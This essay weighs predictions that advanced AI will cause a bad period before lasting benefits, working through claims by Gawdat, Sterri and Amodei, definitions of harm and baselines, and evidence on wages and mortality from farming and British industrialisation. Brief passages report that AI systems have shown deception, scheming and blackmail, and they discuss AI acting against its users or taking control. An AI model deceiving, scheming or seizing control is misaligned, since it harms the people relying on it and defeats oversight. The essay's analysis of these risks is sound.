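# Will advanced AI do serious harm before it does good? How to judge "worse before better" predictions

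## The claim and who makes it

The worse-before-better claim is the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will first cause a period of serious net harm and then bring large, lasting benefits. People who hold it agree with optimists about AI's long-term effects and with pessimists about the years before then. AI will help some people and harm others in any decade, so "net harm" means that the harm outweighs the good during the early period.

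Advanced AI here means transformative AI, which is defined by its effects: it changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a related term, "powerful AI", in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines it by its abilities, as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system could exist for years before it transformed anything, because hospitals, courts and factories take time to change. Two forecasts can therefore sound alike but be years apart if one counts from the invention and the other from the transformation.

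A "bad period" is the time when AI has made things worse than a stated baseline, for a stated group and by a stated measure. The baseline may be life before AI or how the world would have developed without it.

Harm and benefit can follow each other in four orders:

- **Worse then better.** AI takes over most office work within ten years and unemployment stays high for another ten. Afterwards cheap energy, medicine and goods leave nearly everyone better off than before.
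- **Better then worse.** AI systems cure diseases and run businesses well for years, and then, once they are strong enough, act against the people who rely on them. Amodei warns that faults of this kind may stay hidden through testing and small-scale use.
- **Worse throughout.** The owners of the machines no longer need workers, pay them a little to live on, then pay them less, and nobody is in a position to make them stop.
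- **Better throughout.** New tools raise output and pay bit by bit, and people who lose one job find another. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025) fits here: the think tank argues that two centuries of great technological advances brought no widespread job losses or social instability, and that AI is not different enough to break the pattern.

### How sure the claimants are

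People use "worse before better" to make three claims of different strength. The strongest is that a bad period is inevitable, and the second is that such a period is likely unless people prepare. The weakest is that it is a risk worth planning for, with no probability attached. A quiet 2030s would refute the first claim, but it would be little evidence against the claim that planning was wise.

Mo Gawdat comes closest to calling the harm inevitable. He was chief business officer of Google X, the "moonshot" division of Google's parent company, and now writes books about AI and happiness. On 4 August 2025 he told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, that the world was going to hit a "short-term dystopia" and that "There's no escaping that." The Singju Post (2025) published the transcript. Gawdat said the dystopia would last 12 to 15 years, with escalating signs in 2026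 and "a clear slip" in 2027. Counted from 2027, it would end between 2039 and 2042. Elsewhere in the conversation he described the same period as already under way, which would make it end about two years sooner. Business Today's *'Next 15 years will be hell...'* (2025) summarised the prediction as hell before heaven.

Gawdat argues that every technology magnifies what people can already do, as a car magnifies a walker's speed. AI has arrived while the people best placed to use it are competing for money and military advantage, and he blames that competition rather than AI itself. Each company and state believes it would lose its position if it fell behind, so none of them slows down. He calls this race the first dilemma and expects the harms from it to be largely political. Cheap weapons let weak groups threaten strong ones (his example is a $3,000 drone sent against a warship), and the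 strong respond with surveillance and forced compliance. He also expects machines to take most jobs. *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that he called the idea that AI will create new jobs "100% crap". In the same exchange, he told Bartlett that he was not sure about anything.

Gawdat expects the bad period to end with a complete handover to AI. Once one army lets AI direct its missiles, he argues, the generals on the other side will be too slow and will have to do the same, until no human makes the decisions. He expects the machines to be wiser than the generals. An AI told to kill a million people would instead settle the matter with the opposing AI in a microsecond. In another interview, Digital Disruption's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he gives a reason from physics: the universe tends towards disorder, intelligence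 restores order, and the greatest intelligence does so with the least waste, including of lives.

The whole "better" half of his prediction depends on this argument, which is weak. Nothing in the physics shows that a very capable system would treat human deaths as waste, and such a system might equally treat human beings as a wasteful use of resources.

Gawdat is also certain of less than the headlines suggest. He is sure that the bad period is starting, but leaves its length and depth open. When he published his book *Scary Smart* in 2021, he still thought people could change course. He has since given that up, and in the Digital Disruption interview he calls the dystopia inevitable because it has already started. But he says people can still affect its "duration and intensity", even enough to make it a blip, and explains that by "inevitable" he means only that he is strongly convinced.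 He also gives two different waits for the handover, 12 to 15 years and 5 to 7 (at most 12). Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, a report on the Bartlett interview, presents the later utopia only as something Gawdat thinks possible, although he had told Bartlett that it would come. Almost any troubled year would supply the "signs" he expected for 2026. The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), the publicity for his return to the podcast on 1 June 2026, is more specific and predicts that 30% of jobs will be gone by 2027.

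Aksel Braanen Sterri, a researcher at the University of Oslo, is closer to the view that things go badly unless people prepare. *AI and the Transition Paradox*, his essay, probably dates from about 2022, because the Oxford blog Practical Ethics lists it just before a post about the dispute over AI-made art in its index of posts on artificial intelligence. The essay begins with what Sterri calls the prevailing story among both optimists and pessimists. In that story, AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks, which creates enormous wealth. Employers then have little use for ordinary labour, so people lose their main income and whatever meaning, status and belonging their jobs gave them. Sterri thinks the story is open to challenge but accepts it for the sake of argument. In the story, the wealth arrives together with the unemployment, but any means of getting it to the people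 who have lost their pay comes later.

Sterri calls finding such a means the easy question. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed taxing companies and property to give everyone a basic income, and Sterri points out that retired people, who already live on something similar, report being happier than people in work. The hard question is how to get governments to do it. On one account, which Sterri takes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, countries spend more on health, schooling and social insurance as they grow richer, so the wealth from AI would lead governments to provide more support. Sterri finds it more plausible that ordinary people had to fight for these things. Workers could stop production by striking, elites feared revolution after 1917, and full employment gave workers more bargaining power. AI weakens all of that leverage. It also shrinks the tax revenue from wages and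 consumption just when governments would need more of it. The paradox is that the more workers AI replaces, the harder it becomes to build the institutions that would make their lives good without work.

Sterri therefore only partly supports the worse-before-better claim. If the prevailing story is right, he expects things to get worse, but he expects the dystopia to last unless the paradox is solved. An obvious objection is that unemployed people could still vote for a basic income. Sterri answers that they may turn on immigrants or foreign powers instead, and that democracy may not survive once neither the economy nor the army needs ordinary people. Both his answer and any extension of Pinker's pattern to a world without work are speculation about a society that has never existed.

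In a later paper, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that if AI replaces workers rapidly, significant unemployment and loss of welfare are likely. People need time to search for new jobs and retrain, and some will see no point in retraining for work that AI may take over before they qualify. Sterri and Skjelbred note that economists disagree about the long run.

Amodei makes the most modest claim, that the harm is a risk worth planning for, and he uses a phrase much older than the present worry about AI. The astronomer Carl Sagan described humanity as passing through a "technological adolescence" in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a magazine article of the late 1970s. The troubles he listed were nuclear arsenals, national antagonisms, poverty, shortages and damage to the environment. He argued that a single radio message from another world would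 show that it is possible to survive such a period. A civilisation even slightly behind ours would have no radio astronomy, so any message we receive will most likely come from one far ahead of us, which must have survived its own dangerous age.

It would not show that survival is likely, and Sagan knew that the silence so far could mean that technical civilisations destroy themselves early. He thought it was too soon to despair. The metaphor of adolescence suggests better odds than his argument supports, because most adolescents grow up and nobody has any record of how often civilisations survive this stage.

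Amodei takes the phrase "technological adolescence" from *Contact*, the film of Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer would like to ask aliens how they got through theirs without destroying themselves. He expects humanity to undergo "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He is calling the passage inevitable, and a turbulent passage need not be a period of net harm. He does not claim "certainty or even likelihood" for the dangers themselves, because AI may advance more slowly than he imagines and some or all of the risks may never materialise. If people act decisively and carefully, he thinks the odds of getting through are good, with a hugely better world on the other side.

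To set out the dangers, Amodei asks what a national security adviser would make of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. The adviser would have five worries. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even if they worked peacefully, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth among very few people. Finally, the speed of the change might destabilise societies in unforeseen ways.

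Amodei's worry that AI could have hostile aims conflicts directly with Gawdat's prediction that AI will rescue us by taking control. Amodei has the stronger argument. He rejects the theory that training must make AI seek power, but he reports that AI systems have already shown deception, scheming and blackmail, and that developers cannot reliably predict what a model will pick up in training. This doesn't show that powerful systems will be hostile, but it is a reason to doubt any assurance that their intelligence will make them kind.

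Amodei is less guarded about work, where he makes a prediction instead of only describing a risk to plan for. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports his forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Kahn does not think Amodei is insincere, but he calls the essay partly a marketing message because the precautions it recommends match the way Anthropic sells itself. Gawdat has an AI start-up and a new book to promote. These interests don't make either man's prediction false, but a reader should want reasons that don't depend on the speaker's authority.

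### Why harm might come first

People who make this prediction give three kinds of reasons. The economic adjustment argument is that AI displaces workers and forces firms to reorganise straight away, while new jobs, new skills and ways of sharing the gains take years to develop. The misuse argument is that criminals, terrorists and aggressive states can exploit a new capability sooner than anyone can build defences against it. The catastrophic risk argument is that the chance of an irreversible disaster rises as AI becomes powerful and falls once people learn to control it.

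Sterri's essay depends almost entirely on economic adjustment, though it also includes the political struggle over the gains. Gawdat combines lost jobs with misuse and denies that AI in full control would threaten humanity. Amodei draws on all three families, so good news about any one of them does less to resolve his concerns. If the labour market adjusted smoothly, Sterri's paradox would lose its basis, but most of Amodei's list would be unaffected.

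## State the claim so that it can be checked

Gawdat, Sterri and Amodei could live through the same ten years and disagree about whether those years were bad. "Worse" leaves five things open: whose lives count, what to measure, what to compare it with, whether risk counts as well as actual harm, and how severe and how long the trouble must be. A forecaster who decides these only afterwards can nearly always claim to have been right.

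Philosophers have had trouble with the word "harm" too. Ben Bradley called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), who quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to keep the notion by defining it formally. In their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a stated default. Under either approach, a forecaster has to name a quantity and the level it must fall below to count as harm.

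### One example, several answers

Suppose 100 people each earn 100 a year. AI arrives, ten of them lose half their income for five years, and the other ninety gain 4%. Total income falls from 10,000 to 9,860, a drop of 1.4%. The median person, who is in the middle when everyone is ranked by income, gains 4%. If the ninety gain 6% instead, total income rises by 0.4%, but the ten still lose half their income.

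Now suppose that without AI everyone's income would have grown by 2% a year, reaching 110.4 after five years. The median person, at 104, is better off than before AI but worse off than they would have been without it.

| After five years | Ninety gain 4% | Ninety gain 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Total income, against before AI | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| Median person, against before AI | +4% | +6% |
| Each of the ten, against before AI | −50% | −50% |
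| Total income, against the no-AI path | −10.7% | −9.1% |
| Median person, against the no-AI path | −5.8% | −4.0% |

### Whose lives, and by what measure

The total is the most natural reading of "net harm" because it includes every gain and loss. But small gains for many people can hide the ruin of a few, as happens when the ninety gain 6%. The median describes an ordinary person's experience but hides even more, since 49 of the 100 people could lose everything and the median person would still be 4% up.

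A forecaster could instead look only at the worst-hit group. This would count the harm to the ten, but every large economic change hurts somebody, so the prediction cannot fail if the forecaster can choose the group afterwards.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, propose a compromise that adds up the harm to individuals and then adds a penalty if some group suffers far more than the average person. They include the penalty for fairness, because a policy that hurts 1,000 people out of 100,000 looks much worse if all of them belong to one poor minority than if they are a random selection. In the income example, the average loss is 50 among the ten and 5 across all 100 people. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap triggers the penalty and how large the penalty is. The method is useful to a forecaster because it requires a list of groups in advance.

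It also matters whether the group consists of the same people throughout, because life in a country can get worse and then better while some of its people experience only the worse part. A clerk who loses her job at 58, for example, may die before the good decades begin.

Income is a convenient measure because governments have published it regularly for decades. But adding up incomes gives a pound lost by a poor person the same weight as a pound gained by a rich one. Economists often assume instead that equal percentage changes matter equally, which means adding up the logarithms of people's incomes. On that assumption, the ninety would have to gain about 8% to make up for the ten's losses, whereas a gain of 5.6% would restore total income. A gain of 6% would raise total income but lower total welfare by this measure.

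The choice between income and employment could matter even more. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee that dates American recessions gives most weight to the number of people on payrolls and to real personal income less transfers (income adjusted for inflation, excluding government payments). If AI took most jobs and the state replaced the lost pay in full, payrolls would collapse while households could buy as much as before. Anyone who thinks that work gives people status and meaning, as in Sterri's prevailing story, would still call this a bad period, but would need a measure of status or meaning to show it.

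Counting accidents is not enough to test the claim either. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a set of definitions from an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A lawful redundancy does not clearly fit any of these categories. A list of harms also leaves out benefits, so it cannot show that the harm outweighs them.

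### Worse than what?

Comparing life with AI to life before it is easy to check because anyone can look up the earlier figures. The forecaster must still name a year, since 2019, 2022 and 2026 give different baselines. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the view that being worse off than before is a harm. She argues that this view is more plausible than the more prominent one, which compares people with how they would otherwise have been. But the before-and-after comparison has a serious weakness for judging AI, because it attributes to AI the damage from any pandemic or war that happens at the same time, as well as growth that would have happened anyway.

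Comparing against the path without AI avoids that mistake, but nobody can observe that path. In the example, the median person falls behind only if growth without AI would have been more than about 0.8% a year. An optimist who assumes 0.5% and a pessimist who assumes 2% can therefore look at the same pay data and disagree about whether AI left the median person worse off.

The baseline can even reverse the order of harm and benefit. Suppose the 4% gain arrives at once and income then stays at 104. After one year the median person is ahead of the no-AI path, which has reached 102. After two years they are level, and by the fifth year the no-AI path is well ahead. This person is better off throughout than before AI, but first better off and then worse off than they would have been without it.

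Arguments also often rely on an unstated comparison. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that comes up on a stationary car in its way. With no time to hand control to its driver, Bob, it steers into a safety fence and injures him. He would have been injured much more severely if the car had done nothing, but he claims that he would have found a better way out if it had alerted him. Critics of AI companies often reason as Bob does, comparing what happened with what would have happened if someone had introduced AI more carefully. That is a fair standard for assigning blame, but AI could fail it every year and still leave everyone better off than they would have been without AI.

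No definition of harm can determine which baseline to use. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), for example, gives a formal definition that works only once the user has chosen a way to score outcomes and a default action. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default in medicine is inaction, a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody. Similarly, under a no-AI baseline, if governments blocked a medical AI that would have saved a million people, those deaths would not count as harm. That omission is tolerable in a forecast about what AI will do, but not in an argument about whether to stop it.

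### Damage done or risk borne

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone during a decade, but the catastrophe doesn't happen. The decade was harmless if we count only actual damage, but if we count risk, it had 800 million expected deaths (10% of eight billion people), more than any war has caused. Much of what Amodei fears is risk of this kind, so for his list, whether to count risk can matter more than the other four choices together.

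Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to danger is itself a harm. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that it is not, because a risk that never materialises does not interfere with anyone's interests, although imposing it may still be wrong. Stefansson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that it can be, if the probability is objective and we understand objective probability in the right way. Even if Stefansson is right, this helps forecasters little, because the figures quoted for AI catastrophe are estimates, and experts who disagree about the danger beforehand may well still disagree after it has passed without a catastrophe.

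Public alarm can't replace the missing measurement either. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, so about five of them will die. People find this trivial when the risk comes from driving to buy headache pills, but grave when it comes from a poisonous gas in their city. Beckers and colleagues explain that familiarity makes the difference, because we treat small everyday risks as zero and exaggerate frightening new ones. AI may well become familiar, and alarm could then fade while the danger stayed the same or grew.

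Definitions of "AI incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD calls an event an "AI incident" if it leads to actual harm and an "AI hazard" if the harm is only potential. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for events that did or could have caused harm. An AI system that nearly shut down a power grid would be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. A bet on the number of incidents in 2030 should therefore specify which definition it uses.

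The safest course is to forecast damage and risk separately. The risk forecast needs a stand-in that people can look up, such as the median answer in a named survey of experts, though such a survey only records opinions.

### How deep and how long

Unless the claim sets a minimum size for the harm, it is almost bound to come true, because any technology that changes the economy will cause a bad quarter somewhere. Gawdat's prediction of 12 to 15 years is far bolder than a prediction of "some period".

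When the NBER dates recessions, it looks for a significant decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, but an extreme value on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The American downturn of 2020 lasted only from February to April, but the NBER called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread. A forecast about AI could similarly treat a 20% fall for one year like a 5% fall for four. It should state in advance how it will weigh depth against duration, especially if people are betting on it. The NBER's own approach is better suited to history than to bets, because it has no fixed rule for weighting its measures and announces its dates only months later, when the data have settled.

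The claim also needs to define when the bad period ends. The NBER dates the end of a recession to the trough, when activity is at its lowest and about to rise. Activity can take much longer to return to its old peak, and longer still to return to its old trend. If the ten people in the example return to an income of 100 after five years, they have recovered to their old level but are still 9.4% below where they would have been without AI.

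Leaving a gap between "worse" and "better" also helps. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a child's birthday party where guests are expected to bring a present costing $15 to $20. A cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and anything in between does neither. With a similar band around the baseline, ordinary fluctuations in the statistics cannot count as things getting worse and then better.

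### The condition hidden in the claim

"Worse before better" also predicts that the world recovers, but this half gets much less attention. A 2026 forum post shows how easy it is to overlook. Its author reasons from what agriculture and industry did to the people who lived through their arrival, and offers odds of 2 to 1 on a bad period. But the bet applies only if, in 2040, transhumanists (people who want technology to transform human life) agree that the world has reached at least a moderately good future with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). If they do, the author expects widespread agreement that AI was clearly net negative at some earlier time.

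Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of two thirds. To get the probability of the whole sequence, multiply this by the probability of the good future, for which the post gives no figure. Assume it is 60%:

P(bad period, then good future) = P(good future) × P(bad period, given good future) = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4

So someone who accepts the odds and is fairly hopeful about AI should still think the sequence probably will not happen. The other 60% is a 20% chance that the good future comes without an agreed bad period and a 40% chance that it does not come by 2040. For the sequence to be more likely than not, the chance of the good future would have to exceed 75%.

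People in a bad period also cannot use the odds to work out how likely it is to end well. That depends on how many of the futures that do not turn out well also contain a bad period, which the bet does not specify. If all of them do, then 40 of the 80 futures with a bad period turn out well, and the chance of recovery is 50%. If only half of them do, because in the rest superintelligence never arrives and nothing much goes wrong, the chance is 40 out of 60, or two thirds. In the first case, a bad period is evidence against a good future, because the chance of one drops from 60% to 50%.

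The post gives its odds without much confidence and sets no minimum length for the bad period. The bet also depends on what people will agree about in 2040, so it measures how they remember the period as much as what their lives were like.

### Judging from a good outcome

Every bad period that people in that good future could remember would have ended in recovery, because they would be living in the recovery. They might naturally conclude that hard times lead to good ones. Managers make the same mistake when they study only successful companies. Bold gambles look wise to them because the companies that such gambles ruined have disappeared.

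*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) works out the effect for natural disasters such as giant volcanic eruptions. Let P be the chance that a disaster strikes and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a disaster in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is one half and Q is one tenth, then of 100 worlds, 50 escape the disaster, 45 perish and 5 survive it. Only 5 of the 55 worlds that still have people, or about 9%, have a disaster in their past, although disaster struck half of all worlds. Those 5 disasters also look survivable, although humanity died out in 45 of the 50 worlds that were struck.

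Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes Ćirković's conclusion that the historical record makes us underestimate such risks. Thomas argues that long survival is itself evidence that fatal disasters are rare, and that this cancels the bias. The strength of the evidence depends on how the sample was chosen. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, he learns almost nothing from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

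Thomas is persuasive about long records, but his argument needs many trials, and transformative AI may arrive only once. Suppose the chance of surviving such a transition is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. Twenty survivals in a row would favour 90% by more than 100,000 to 1, but a single survival would favour it by only 1.8 to 1. The 2040 bet also picks its cases by how they ended, as the researcher does with his centenarians, so we can use it to learn how good futures begin but not to predict how bad periods end.

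### A checkable version

A usable forecast fills in every line of the following template. The entries, including the probabilities, are only an illustration.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | People aged 25 to 64 in the United States, whoever they are at the time |
| Measure | Median income after tax and inflation, including government benefits |
| Baseline | A no-AI path that grows 1% a year from 2025 |
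| Sign that AI is the cause | Incomes fall furthest in occupations on a list of AI-exposed jobs published before 2027 |
| Damage or risk | Damage only |
| Bad period | At least 5% below the path for three years running, starting before 2035 |
| Recovery | At least 10% above the path in 2045 |
| Probability | Bad period 40%; recovery if it happens 50%; whole sequence 20% |

If median income in 2025 is set at 100, the path reaches 105.1 in 2030, and the line for a bad year is 99.8. If people in 2030 earned about what they did in 2025, it would therefore be close to a bad year. A slump that hit builders as hard as programmers would not count, because it would fail the test of cause. The recovery line for 2045 is 134.2. If incomes fell below the bad-year line in 2031 and were still below it in 2045, the forecaster would have been right about the harm, but the claim would be false because incomes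 had not recovered.

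## Build a base rate from earlier transitions

After defining a bad period, a forecaster needs a starting probability for it. One option is to use the base rate, which is how often such a period occurred in comparable past cases. For the worse-before-better claim, those cases are earlier technologies that changed how most people lived.

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), the forum post that offers the 2040 bet, accepts that technology has improved life in the long run but objects that this view skips over the transitions. It claims that farming and industry, arguably the two largest technological changes in history, both hurt the vast majority of the people they immediately affected. In its account, farming brought more food but also some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, and industry brought cheap goods but also about a century of dangerous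 factories, pollution and disease.

In the post, the transitions begin with a short good phase, followed by a long bad one and then a lasting good one. The author says that farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods. Trouble came later, from crowding, war and the power of whoever controlled the surplus. On this view, the usefulness of today's AI tools is no evidence against a bad period to come. The argument is also harder to refute because it fits early benefits as well as early harms.

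The author recognised that the two cases behind the idea could not also test it, so he or she asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. It listed farming, writing, metalworking (especially iron), the fossil-fuel industrial revolution, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. Asked neutrally about the near-term impact of each, ChatGPT gave only benefits. Asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been net negative for most of the people it first affected, it made that case for all five. The author admits that the second question was leading. A plausible case can be made for almost anything, so these answers add little evidence, and the argument still rests on farming and industry.

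### Farming and health

Archaeologists judge the health of prehistoric people from bones and teeth. Long bones show adult height, which is reduced by hunger or illness in childhood. Grooves in tooth enamel form when a child's growth is interrupted, and tooth decay is a sign of a starchy diet. In many regions, early farmers were shorter and had worse teeth than the foragers before them. They also lived in permanent villages, close to animals and waste, where infections spread easily.

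These remains are hard to interpret. Height depends on genes as well as food, and farming reached much of Europe with migrants, so part of the difference in height may reflect ancestry. Childhood illness marks the bones only if the child lives long enough, so more marked skeletons can mean that more children fell ill or that sick children lived longer. A decline in health is still the most likely explanation, because several kinds of evidence support it, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

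The ten-thousand-year figure is much weaker than the claim that health declined. It treats the whole time between the start of farming and industrialization as one bad period, although continents took up farming at different times and people's health varied greatly over that time. It also implies that the bad period ended only when industry arrived. In that case, farming never reached its own "better" stage, and the recovery came from the industrial revolution, which the author counts as a second example of harm coming first. The two cases would then be parts of one sequence instead of two independent trials.

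In the comments, one reader argued that early farming was worthwhile because a population ten times larger meant more security, potential partners and family. The reader conceded after the author replied that rulers taxed the surplus away and that farmers, who could no longer roam, faced more violence and failed harvests. Another reader compared totals instead of averages, noting that there were probably more well-off people in AD 1000 than people of any kind in 10,000 BC. This comparison matters only to someone who counts additional lives as a benefit, and the author answered that it would be little comfort to people whose own lives are about to get worse.

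### How many Britons worked in factories?

The author writes that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. That is too high by a factor of more than ten. The official report on the 1841 census, reprinted by Vision of Britain, gives a population of 18,655,981 for Great Britain (*Introduction*). It counts 423,626 people in cotton, wool, silk and flax factories in 1839 (*Textiles*), or 2.3% of the population. Lord Ashley gave Parliament almost the same number, 419,590, in a speech that Engels (1845) quotes in *Condition of the Working Class in England*.

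The claim still fails if we count factories other than textile mills. Vision of Britain's *Occupational Structure* lists 1,140,906 people in manufacture of every kind, including those who worked at home, or 6.1% of the population. Adding commerce and trade, which includes every baker and shopkeeper, brings the total to 3,110,376, or 16.7%. The share passes a third only if we divide that total by the 7.7 million people whom the census listed under some occupation or status.

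Official figures may also have missed some children. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) linked children in cotton factory records to the 1851 census and found that the census under-reported children's factory work by a third. But even if the 1839 returns had missed a third of all textile workers under 18, adding them would raise the share of the population only to about 2.8%.

The error matters because it treats the typical Briton as a mill worker. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together accounted for only 13.4% of employment (Crafts, 2020, *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*). Finding out how most people fared requires pay and death rates for the whole country.

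### What happened to wages

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names a period of British history after Engels, who thought that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

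Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. The new technology increased the demand for capital such as machines, buildings and city housing, which raised the rate of profit. In his model, saving comes from property owners' income, so higher profits led to more investment. While the stock of capital was too small for the new technology, income shifted from wages to profits. By mid-century the stock had caught up, after which wages grew in line with output.

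Allen's account gives the worse-before-better claim a reason for the recovery as well as the harm, which the other historical cases don't. But the recovery depended on new capital needing workers. An additional mill or railway increased the demand for people to run it, and machines that ran themselves would increase that demand much less. Even if Allen is right about Britain, anyone who expects a similar recovery with AI needs a separate argument that AI will still need workers.

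Economic historians also dispute the numbers. Crafts repeats Allen's calculation of output per worker and gets 39%, not 46%. Estimates of real wages differ far more:

| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using Feinstein's wages and a revised cost of living | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, pay grew faster than output and there was no pause to explain. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some respects and worse in others, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that even Clark's wage estimates show a pause, though a weaker one. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher estimates.

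Crafts keeps Allen's wage data but challenges his conclusion that income shifted from workers to owners. "Real wages" can mean two things. To measure how well workers lived, one divides their pay by the prices of what they bought. To measure their share of national income, one has to divide it by the prices of everything the country produced:

labour's share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

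The two sets of prices moved apart because Britain exported cotton goods that were rapidly getting cheaper. Allen had no good annual index of output prices, so he used the cost of living. Crafts had a newer index, and gives these levels, with 1770 set at 100:

| Year | Output per worker | Wages ÷ cost of living | Wages ÷ price of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
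| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

On Crafts's figures, output per worker rose by 26% between 1800 and 1840, and wages divided by the price of output rose by 34%. Labour's share of national income therefore increased, from 55.8% to 59.2%. By 1860 it was 60.2%, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4%. The share going to profits also grew, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but this came at the expense of landowners, whose share from rent fell by almost the same amount.

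Every estimate puts average real wages in 1840 at or above their 1780 level. Real wages barely changed between 1790 and 1820, but in Crafts's figures, which are ten years apart, they never fall below their 1770 level. The average worker's pay therefore stagnated for decades but didn't fall below its level before the machines. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* reports that income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860, while the share going to the poorest 65% of people fell from about 29% to 25%. Their average income therefore rose by more than 70%.

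Pay is an incomplete measure, though. Allen mentions evidence that the working year grew longer, in which case people earned more partly because they worked more. British wages also leave out everyone abroad, including the enslaved people who grew cotton for British mills. A forecaster who counted them would have a much stronger case that industry did great harm first.

### What would have happened without the machines

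Wages might have stagnated even without industrialization, because Britain's population was growing unusually fast. It grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, while the pre-industrial economy could support growth of only a little under 0.5% before wages began to fall. By 1820 there were about 35% more people than that slower rate would have produced. Crafts and a co-author had estimated that each additional 1% of population lowered wages by about 0.7%, so in the pre-industrial economy the extra people would have lowered wages by about a quarter. Wages actually rose by 11.6%, so by this standard industry prevented a fall in pay.

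*When Did Growth Begin*, which estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, also attributes the pause to population growth. Allen partly agrees, but concludes that the pause also required faster productivity growth. When he removes population growth from his model, wages rise with output. When he instead holds productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy doesn't grow and inequality doesn't change. Population growth alone can't explain the pause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860 and wages still rose.

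The comparison with 75 assumes that the additional people would have existed without industry. Factory owners often asked where England's new millions could have found work without machinery, and Engels answered that without it those millions would never have been born. If he was right, a Britain without industry would have had fewer people and steadier wages, and the gain from machinery was roughly 12% instead of about 50%.

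Steam spread slowly, which is another reason not to attribute everything in these decades to the new technology. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its greatest effect came after 1850. Steam can therefore explain very little of what happened to wages before 1830.

### Deaths in the towns

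Industrial towns were dangerous places to live. Around 1840, one person in 29 died each year in Liverpool and one in 30 in Manchester, compared with one in 46 across England, according to *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners for Enquiring into the State of Large Towns and Populous Districts*. The forum post makes the stronger claim that mortality "shot up" in the middle of the century.

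Higher death rates in towns than in the countryside do not show that towns were getting worse. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* finds that urban death rates were much higher in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries than in the nineteenth. The historian Romola Davenport reports in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (2020) that life expectancy across the country rose between about 1760 and 1820, although towns were growing rapidly. By 1850, babies in Liverpool and Manchester were no more likely to die than babies in small market towns had been a century earlier.

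National life expectancy stagnated from 1820 to 1870, according to *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018). Campop, a Cambridge research group on the history of population, is studying an apparent reversal in Manchester between 1820 and 1850, and Davenport found good evidence that mortality rose in many places around that time.

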